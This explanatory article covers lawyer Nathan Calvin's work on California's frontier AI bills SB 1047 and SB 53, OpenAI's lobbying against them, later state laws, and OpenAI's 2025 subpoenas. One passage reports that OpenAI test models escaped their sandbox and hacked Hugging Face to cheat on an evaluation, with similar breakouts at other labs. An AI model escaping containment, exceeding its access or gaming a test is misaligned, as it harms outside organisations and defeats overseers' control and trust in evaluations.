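# Nathan Calvin, California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, and OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas

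## Calvin's route into AI policy and the fight over SB 1047

Nathan Calvin is a lawyer who works on AI regulation, mostly in US state legislatures. He is general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, and he worked on two California bills about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on Calvin and Encode as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Calvin described the subpoenas publicly that October, and people argued over whether OpenAI was collecting evidence or pressuring a critic.

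Many of the participants in the 2025 subpoena dispute had already taken sides over SB 1047 in 2024. Encode campaigned for the bill, and Calvin helped draft it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter against it and defended the subpoenas a year later.

### Three sponsors and an outline

Calvin holds a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford. After graduating, he spent a year as a technology policy fellow with the US Senate Judiciary Committee, according to his Encode staff biography, *Nathan Calvin*. He then worked on SB 1047 as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a research nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He later moved to Encode. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes him as a central figure behind SB 53 as well.

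In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write it and then campaigns for it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Its three sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Calvin's employer. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020 as a youth organisation, and by 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeated that figure in its history of the bill, which draws on anonymous accounts from supporters. According to that history, Economic Security California Action came up with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that was included in the bill alongside the safety rules.

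Calvin described the drafting in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded on 19 August 2024. He said Wiener had become interested in AI risk through people in San Francisco, published an "intent bill" that set out aims without detailed rules, and then looked for organisations to turn it into legislation. He said the sponsors supplied the technical detail, but that Wiener wanted to understand and agree with each choice rather than simply defer to them.

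### What the August 2024 text required

The version that went to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to very large models. It covered those whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) also became responsible as a developer if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operations thresholds, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

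The bill targeted "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; or the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other harms of comparable gravity, but excluded harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

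Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm, including harm after someone else modified the model, and the company had to publish a redacted version. A developer could not release a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, who could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for repeat violations. Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers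 could report concerns to the state without retaliation.

This was much milder than the bill Wiener introduced in February. Calvin listed the changes in a debate that August on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. The amendments removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also removed the rule that companies make their submissions under penalty of perjury, which critics had turned into the claim that the bill would send startup founders to prison. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The dollar floor was also an amendment, added after researchers reading the draft online pointed out that 10^26 operations would get cheaper every year, so a threshold based on computing power alone would eventually cover small companies.

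Some of this came from Anthropic, the AI developer behind the Claude models. KQED reported that the company had told Wiener it could not support the bill without amendments. According to Calvin, Anthropic got a good fraction of them, and it then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The new regulator did not disappear entirely, because the final text still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency would issue.

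### Promises into law

Calvin summarized SB 1047 as attaching legal consequences to promises the companies had already made. Leading developers had signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and cybersecurity at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Calvin thought competition would lead companies to break them, because each company gains by shipping quickly, even though all of them lose if one ships something catastrophic. He cited former lab employees who said commercial pressure was already taking priority.

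The argument that "they already do this" is fair for the bill's testing and security rules, but it undersells the rest of the bill. When asked how the bill differed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Calvin named outside audits, whistleblower protection and liability, which were the bill's strongest provisions.

Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center and the bill's first public critic, doubted that the state could make the other half work. The Government Operations Agency handles back-office services such as personnel and IT. Ball imagined that it would produce long memos telling companies to think about risk, and that companies with ten-billion-dollar computing clusters would tick the boxes and forget about them until something went wrong that no one had been watching for. He also worried that teachers, lawyers, hospitals and other groups with something to lose from AI would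 use the new regulatory system to restrict it. Calvin replied that the bill let companies choose their own tests because they knew more than the state did. This reply addresses Ball's worry about overreach better than his worry about box-ticking.

### How much "reasonable care" would have changed

Everyone in California already has a duty of care under the Civil Code section on negligence, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited that section in its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 1047. Calvin argued that a developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe could face a negligence suit with or without the bill, and that the bill mainly drew this duty to the attention of executives who believed software was exempt. Many of these executives pointed to the liability waivers in software licences.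 Calvin said a waiver binds the person who accepts the licence, but not a bank that somebody hacks with the software, because the bank never agreed to it.

Ball agreed about the bank but not about the state of the law. Courts have rarely held software makers liable for negligence, even though insecure software costs the world billions of dollars a year, and Ball thought this had contributed to the industry's success. In his view, judges might have kept treating AI like other software without SB 1047, but the bill would make liability certain while leaving its extent unclear. He described a scenario in which an ambitious prosecutor brings the first case after a cyberattack, with no record of what the attacker typed into the model, and a single judge decides what it means for a model to have "materially enabled" a crime.

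Calvin conceded that current law was ambiguous and that few suits had succeeded. He cited Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, as a counterexample. Suing a drug company over misuse of its product had also looked hard, he argued, until the opioid crisis became so bad that courts wanted to hold someone responsible.

Ball had the stronger argument on this point. The standard of care was old, but the bill added new duties, gave the attorney general a dedicated right to sue, and voided any contract term meant to waive or shift liability under the act. It also directed courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of comparable companies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that developers would have to guess what courts would find reasonable. He argued that the safest course would be to copy everyone else, and that new approaches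 to safety would carry legal risk. Calvin hoped developers would instead compete to build better safeguards, and the bill's text could have led to either outcome.

Calvin also liked liability because it would cost developers little if the fears proved groundless, since they would owe no damages if their models did no harm. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that this was too dismissive. She was right, because every covered developer would have needed the protocol, the tests and the annual audit whether or not its model was dangerous.

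### Startups and open weights

Calvin answered the charge that SB 1047 would crush startups by saying, "This is not like a mom-and-pop corner store." A company that can spend $100 million training one model can pay to test it. His answer is hard to fault as a description of who had to comply, and in August 2024 no existing model met the bill's thresholds.

The serious objection concerned the many startups and university labs that build on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model does, so anyone can run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama series was the main example. In *Open Letter*, Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would stifle this kind of development. Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, added that open models are also essential to AI safety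 research.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known but weakest version of the complaint, arguing that nobody would build on a model its developer might have to switch off. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a summary for the Carnegie Endowment, presents her argument alongside the amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". The bill's final definition of a full shutdown included that limit, so it did not cover a copy of Llama on a server outside Meta's control. The bill did require cloud operators to have a way to cut off customers, but only those renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

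Ball's version was stronger. Fine-tuning a model usually costs somewhere between a few dollars and a few thousand. Almost no one would reach the $10 million at which responsibility passed to the person doing the tuning, so Meta would stay answerable for nearly every variant of a covered Llama model and every app built on one. It could not see those uses, let alone stop them. He thought the audit rules might do similar damage by accident: if the state decided that a proper audit must look at usage data, an open-weight developer would have none to show. (The final wording is odd here. Read literally, its definition of a "derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only when the tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap ones. Neither Ball nor Calvin read the bill that way, and the safety protocol had to address later modifications in any case.)

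Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that fought the bill most loudly, opposed any liability at the level of the model. It told legislators that cyberattacks and terrorism are already crimes, and that the law should go after the people who commit them. Calvin found that argument persuasive for email and social media, but not for a model that could take down a power grid.

Calvin himself raised a hard case in which Meta tests a future Llama model, finds that it can easily break into critical infrastructure, trains it to refuse such requests, and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the refusals for a trivial sum and causes a disaster. Calvin thought Meta should not be able to disclaim responsibility for a result it could foresee. He stressed that the bill required developers to take reasonable precautions, not to guarantee the outcome. He also stressed that closed models have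 unreliable safeguards too, and that open models costing less than $100 million would keep improving outside the law's scope.

Even so, the objection still applies to the models the bill did cover. A company that has published a model's weights can't watch for abuse or patch the model, as it could if the model were closed. So if its tests find a catastrophic ability and the safeguards can be removed, reasonable care comes close to meaning "don't publish". Calvin accepted that consequence and considered it narrow. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose judgement Calvin said he respected, rejected it on principle. In Calvin's summary, Howard believed that a government should never stop someone from publishing a list of numbers. Ball and Calvin both hoped that technology would solve the problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was working on safeguards that resist removal.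 Ball said that if they worked, the meaning of reasonable care would become obvious, but he was not confident that they would.

### What compliance would have cost

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that "single-digit percents of the cost of training the model" was a reasonable estimate of the cost of complying. That comes to between $1 million and $9 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, the smallest the bill covered. At the same rates, compliance for a billion-dollar model would cost $10 million to $90 million, though the percentage should fall as models get more expensive, since writing a protocol and hiring an auditor don't cost ten times as much when the training run does.

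The figure came from conversations with people who knew the work, and Calvin gave no breakdown. It may overstate the added burden, because the large developers said they were doing much of this already. It also leaves out delayed launches, lawsuits, and models that companies decide not to publish, which worried Ball but would not appear in a compliance budget.

The maximum penalty for a first violation on a $100 million model was about $10 million, and it applied only if the violation had done harm or created an imminent danger. A company at the top of Calvin's estimated range would have spent $9 million to avoid that penalty, so fines alone gave a weak reason to comply. The stronger reasons were damages, which had no such cap, and the prospect of an audit report naming the company.

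### OpenAI's letter

Google, Meta and OpenAI all came out against SB 1047 after opponents had spent months calling it a scheme by big AI companies to shut out competitors. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter on 21 August that it supported the goal of developing frontier systems safely but thought only the federal government should regulate them. Kwon wrote that weapons risks are a matter of national security and belong with federal agencies that have the expertise, and that states competing for the same scarce specialists would weaken everyone. He warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He argued that states should keep to narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

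Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", Silicon Republic reported. That was largely accurate, since Kwon objected to oversight by the state attorney general and the new board but not to the safety protocol or the tests themselves. Ball, who also preferred federal rules, took the letter at face value as a dispute about jurisdiction.

Calvin also said he would prefer a federal law. He had worked in the Senate and did not expect one soon, because Congress had promised a data privacy act for years without passing it. If Congress did act, it could override California's law. He said a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it kept selling in California. He cited Proposition 12, California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped cages, which the Supreme Court had upheld even for farms in other states. Ball objected to that reach, arguing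 that Texans could not vote in California and would not put up with its rules for long.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day, 29 to 9. The sponsors cited 77 percent support among California voters. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Ball had predicted both its passage by the legislature and the veto.

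Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected chiefly to regulating models by size. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, he argued, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so that a large model doing something trivial faced strict standards while a small one making critical decisions faced none. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California did have a role and that acting alone "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

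Calvin had answered the point about size six weeks earlier. He agreed that the bill would miss some dangerous models and compared the threshold to a speed limit, which is arbitrary but tells drivers what is allowed. He said that if a dangerous model ever cost $10,000 to make, no state law would contain it, so it made sense to regulate the expensive ones. Newsom's alternative, looking at how people deploy a system, suits hiring software or medical tools but does little about a terrorist who downloads a model and won't disclose how they plan to use it.

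Calvin and Ball both argued from the models of 2024, which are now out of date. Calvin reasoned that models at GPT-4's scale, around 10^25 operations, had not proved very dangerous, so the uncertainty began with the next larger models. Ball thought progress might level off, in which case the law would have been a burden with no benefit. Progress has not levelled off, which favours Calvin's case for having rules in place early. But capability has also become much cheaper, as Newsom anticipated, so a fixed training-cost threshold is a worse guide to danger in late 2026 than it was when the legislature voted.

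The sponsors responded the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Calvin called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and said of the campaign, "we're just getting started". Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while there was still time to amend the bill. Newsom had also announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on AI rules, and Wiener said he would work with it the following year. Ball suggested that the bill's supporters split it into pieces and see whether transparency requirements or whistleblower protections could pass without the rest, which is roughly the approach SB 53 took.

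## SB 53: what Calvin and Encode won, and what OpenAI asked for

Newsom's expert group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published their final report on 17 June 2025 without endorsing any bill. They recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, along with incident reporting, independent evaluation of models and broader whistleblower protection. As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

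Wiener's new bill, SB 53, turned much of this into legislation. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, lists its sponsors as Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newcomer, the Secure AI Project. Calvin was by then at Encode, which had three full-time employees, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law...* He told Goldman that he had avoided a public quarrel with OpenAI during the negotiations because he wanted the debate to be about the bill's merits. It is hard to credit Calvin with any single clause, because the working group supplied most of the bill's ideas and Encode was one of three sponsors.

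### What came out before the vote

Opponents of SB 1047 campaigned in public in 2024. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, they did most of their lobbying against SB 53 in Wiener's office the next year, and complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Calvin said some of them were "just never going to be happy" with a bill.

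They got much of what they wanted. In July the bill still required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give an auditing industry time to grow. By 11 September, the date of the committee's next analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules. Companies would now send their assessments of risks from internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. The committee wrote that these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

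Dropping the audits took the bill further from the working group's report, which had stressed independent evaluation. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups could cite the same report against the bill. In it, the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size because a small developer can build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The trade groups also wanted 60 days to correct violations and a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They got neither, and continued to oppose the bill unless it was amended further.

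Anthropic, California's labour federation and dozens of advocacy groups supported SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the bill's duties.

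The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

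A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for these risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't set a required level of safety, so a company can make modest promises, and it can weaken them later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

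Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller developers' reports cover little more than the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outsiders took part in them. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside sees it.

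Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of model weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wiener's office called the requirement to report such deception a world first.

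The new whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Other employees keep the general protection they already had under California law.

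Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty if they don't.

### What the sponsors gave up

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
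|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in company revenue |
| Safety plan | Protocol due before training, with a redacted version made public | Public framework that the company must follow |
| Release | No release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but a transparency report at release |
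| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeat violations, after harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
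| Liability for a catastrophe | Attorney general could sue for damages | No new liability |
| Changing the scope | State agency resets the computing thresholds | Department of Technology advises the legislature |

SB 53 kept only one of SB 1047's strongest provisions, whistleblower protection, and applied it to fewer people. It dropped outside audits and liability, along with any power for the state to stop a company from releasing a model that the company's own tests had found dangerous.

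SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in a few ways. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework even if no one has been hurt. The bill also adds reports on internal use. It doesn't change existing legal remedies, so victims of a disaster could still sue for negligence, though their prospects would be as uncertain as before. Their case might be stronger if the company had broken a published promise.

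The law therefore includes the part of SB 1047 that Calvin had described as holding companies to their promises, but it lets the companies decide what to promise.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name the bill. Lehane asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's AI code of practice, or when they make a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI stood to qualify on both counts, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to testing with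 the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lehane argued that overlapping rules would slow American companies without making anyone safer, and that Chinese competitors would ignore state law. He added that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned that some of the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could form a "patchwork." In March, the company had gone further and asked the federal government to override state AI laws altogether (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, 2025).

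The worry about duplication was reasonable. The point about expertise had little to do with SB 53, which required companies to publish plans and report incidents but did not require the state to test anything. A CAISI agreement to test a model for national security risks would not oblige OpenAI to publish a safety framework, tell California about an incident or protect an employee who complained. The EU code came closer to SB 53's requirements, but Wiener's office pointed out that companies give their European safety plans to a government agency in private, while SB 53 requires them to publish their plans. Lehane's wording also referred to signing the code without mentioning whether the company then followed it.

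### Three accounts of OpenAI's role

Calvin told Goldman that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's key safety and transparency requirements. After the signing, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin said this was so far from what he had seen that it helped persuade him to speak out. Jason Kwon maintained that OpenAI did not oppose the bill.

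Calvin's reading of the letter is right. Lehane asked for a substitute for all of California's frontier safety requirements, which the legislature was writing in SB 53.

The final law contains a similar but much narrower provision, under which the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's rules on incident reporting. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a company that chooses it but fails to meet it violates California law. The EU code cannot qualify because it isn't federal, and a company's private agreement with CAISI cannot qualify because it isn't a law, regulation or guidance document. No federal alternative replaces the law's requirements for a public framework and transparency reports, or its whistleblower rules.

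So OpenAI did not get what it asked for in the letter. The limited federal option was in the bill's text by 5 September, less than four weeks after Lehane wrote. That timing is consistent with OpenAI having had some influence but doesn't establish it.

Kwon's account is true only in a formal sense. OpenAI does not appear on the Assembly committee's lists of supporters and opponents, which include Anthropic and several trade groups, but it did ask the governor to let it satisfy the law by other means.

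Whether Lehane's phrase "worked to improve" is accurate depends on what counts as an improvement. In a May 2026 interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane said OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through their governors. Politico wrote that both laws largely reflected the company's preferences. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected any suggestion that one company had engineered the governor's decisions. Calvin's broader charge, that OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53, fits the letter and Lehane's description of the lobbying. It's less clear how much of the weakening OpenAI caused, since the trade groups were also pressing for weaker terms.

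### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

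This is partly because the statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at another company usually injures nobody. The 2025 amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, which made the bill easier to pass but left it poorly suited to the first serious warning signs.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law in a LinkedIn post on 21 August 2026. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply.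 That risk is modest while the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would grow if California lowered the threshold.

Anyone can read the frameworks, but incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of those reports, and the Department of Technology must advise on whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

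### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats. Governor Kathy Hochul's edits replaced the whole text with something close to SB 53, according to The American Prospect, and removed the release ban. Legislators won back a few stronger terms, City & State New York (2025) reported. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

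Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the RAISE Act, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Lehane described much the same strategy more favorably as "reverse federalism", in which large states copy one another's rules until they amount to a national standard. His *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) presents the California, New York and Illinois laws as steps toward that standard. Hochul gave a different reason for the changes. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

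Lehane's account supports Calvin's on what OpenAI wanted and whom it lobbied. It is less clear whether Hochul would have chosen California's text without the lobbying. Either way, the compromise Calvin had helped pass in California became the template for weakening a stronger bill in New York.

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law making Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of large AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to an NBC 5 Chicago report that Encode republished. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, and that Illinois looked "more like a deliberate reset" after a reactive and haphazard approach elsewhere.

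### Preemption and Leading the Future

Encode has also campaigned against federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. It joined a coalition that petitioned Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, not to cosponsor a preemption bill. The petition gathered more than 3,800 signatures. This is compatible with Calvin's 2024 statement that he would prefer a federal law to a California one, because the coalition objected to freezing state protections in return for modest federal rules.

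Calvin's other target in 2026 was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, who narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Calvin argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits until the network got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning.

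The backlash had help from super PACs that favour AI regulation, which spent more than $18 million on ads for Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. About $12 million of that came from a network with ties to Anthropic. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed talk of a moral victory as spin. Leading the Future said it would keep backing candidates who support national rules with "strong and smart guardrails", and OpenAI declined to comment on the group. Dean Ball, Calvin's opponent in the SB 1047 debates, was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures. He thought Leading the Future arguably should have supported Bores, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a moratorium on data centres.

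## The August 2025 subpoenas: what they demanded and what the law allowed

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Musk v. Altman, a federal lawsuit in Oakland, California, to which neither Calvin nor Encode was a party. During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when evidence is gathered, each side can demand documents from the other and from outsiders who may hold evidence. A lawyer in the case can issue such a demand without first asking a judge, so the recipients did not necessarily have to obey; whether they did depended on what the lawsuit was about.

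### The Musk lawsuit and Encode's brief

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding aims. Fortune (2025) reported that late that year he added Microsoft as a defendant and his own AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff. He also asked for a court order to stop OpenAI from restructuring its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation.

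Encode supported that last request and took no position on the rest. On 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI published its case for the restructuring, Encode asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Musk's side consented, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

A judge considering a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are until trial, may weigh the public interest. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) addressed only that question. It argued that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a legal duty to its mission of safe AI. Directors of a public benefit corporation would instead have to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, and they would owe the public no duty under Delaware law.

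The lawyers pointed to two safeguards that might not survive. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. The nonprofit's board could also cancel investors' equity if safety required it. Encode concluded that control over artificial general intelligence was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Encode (2024) announced the brief with supporting statements from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Kwon later called it suspicious that a safety group would side with Musk, but the brief gives an ordinary reason to do so.

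Encode also declared that nobody except itself and its lawyers had contributed money intended to pay for the brief. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against the restructuring, said the company could have learned who was funding Encode's effort just by reading the brief. He was right about the brief's own funding, but the declaration didn't cover Encode's finances in general. It names no donors, and it would have been accurate even if Musk had given Encode a general grant.

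Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction in March 2025, so the motion Encode had supported was already decided when the subpoenas arrived five months later. She wrote that Musk had undermined his claim of irreparable harm by trying to buy OpenAI. In February, he and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for control of the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

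That offer became central to OpenAI's counterclaims of 9 April. OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a relentless campaign against the company through press attacks, posts to his 200 million followers, a pretextual demand for corporate records, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid". OpenAI denied that it was abandoning its nonprofit, which it said would become one of the best-resourced in history. It asked the court to stop Musk's campaign and hold him responsible for the damage.

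In August the judge let OpenAI pursue claims of unfair competition and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting someone else's business relationships). The interference claim concerned Musk's publication of the letter of intent for the bid, according to *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025). These claims gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to look for anyone who had secretly helped Musk.

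### Service on Encode and on Calvin

OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, the first addressed to Encode and the second to Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin gave no date for the second but said it came on a Tuesday evening. A sheriff's deputy knocked on the door as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

Kwon replied that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, and that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers. He said he had been told that the server phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, "so it should not have been a surprise." Both accounts can be true, since Calvin's thread did not say that the visit was unannounced and Kwon did not deny that a deputy came to the house. However, a phone call beforehand would not make a demand for one's private messages any less alarming.

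Rule 45, the federal rule on subpoenas, calls for delivery to the person named, and any adult who is not a party to the case can deliver one. So a personal visit was normal, though the visitor didn't have to be a deputy.

OpenAI's reason for subpoenaing Calvin separately is harder to see. Most of his work files belonged to Encode, which already had its own subpoena, and many of them would have been confidential legal advice because he was Encode's lawyer. A personal subpoena made it easier to reach his own phone and email accounts. Lawyers sometimes need those because people conduct business by text message, but the subpoena also made Calvin personally answerable to a company whose lobbying he was opposing.

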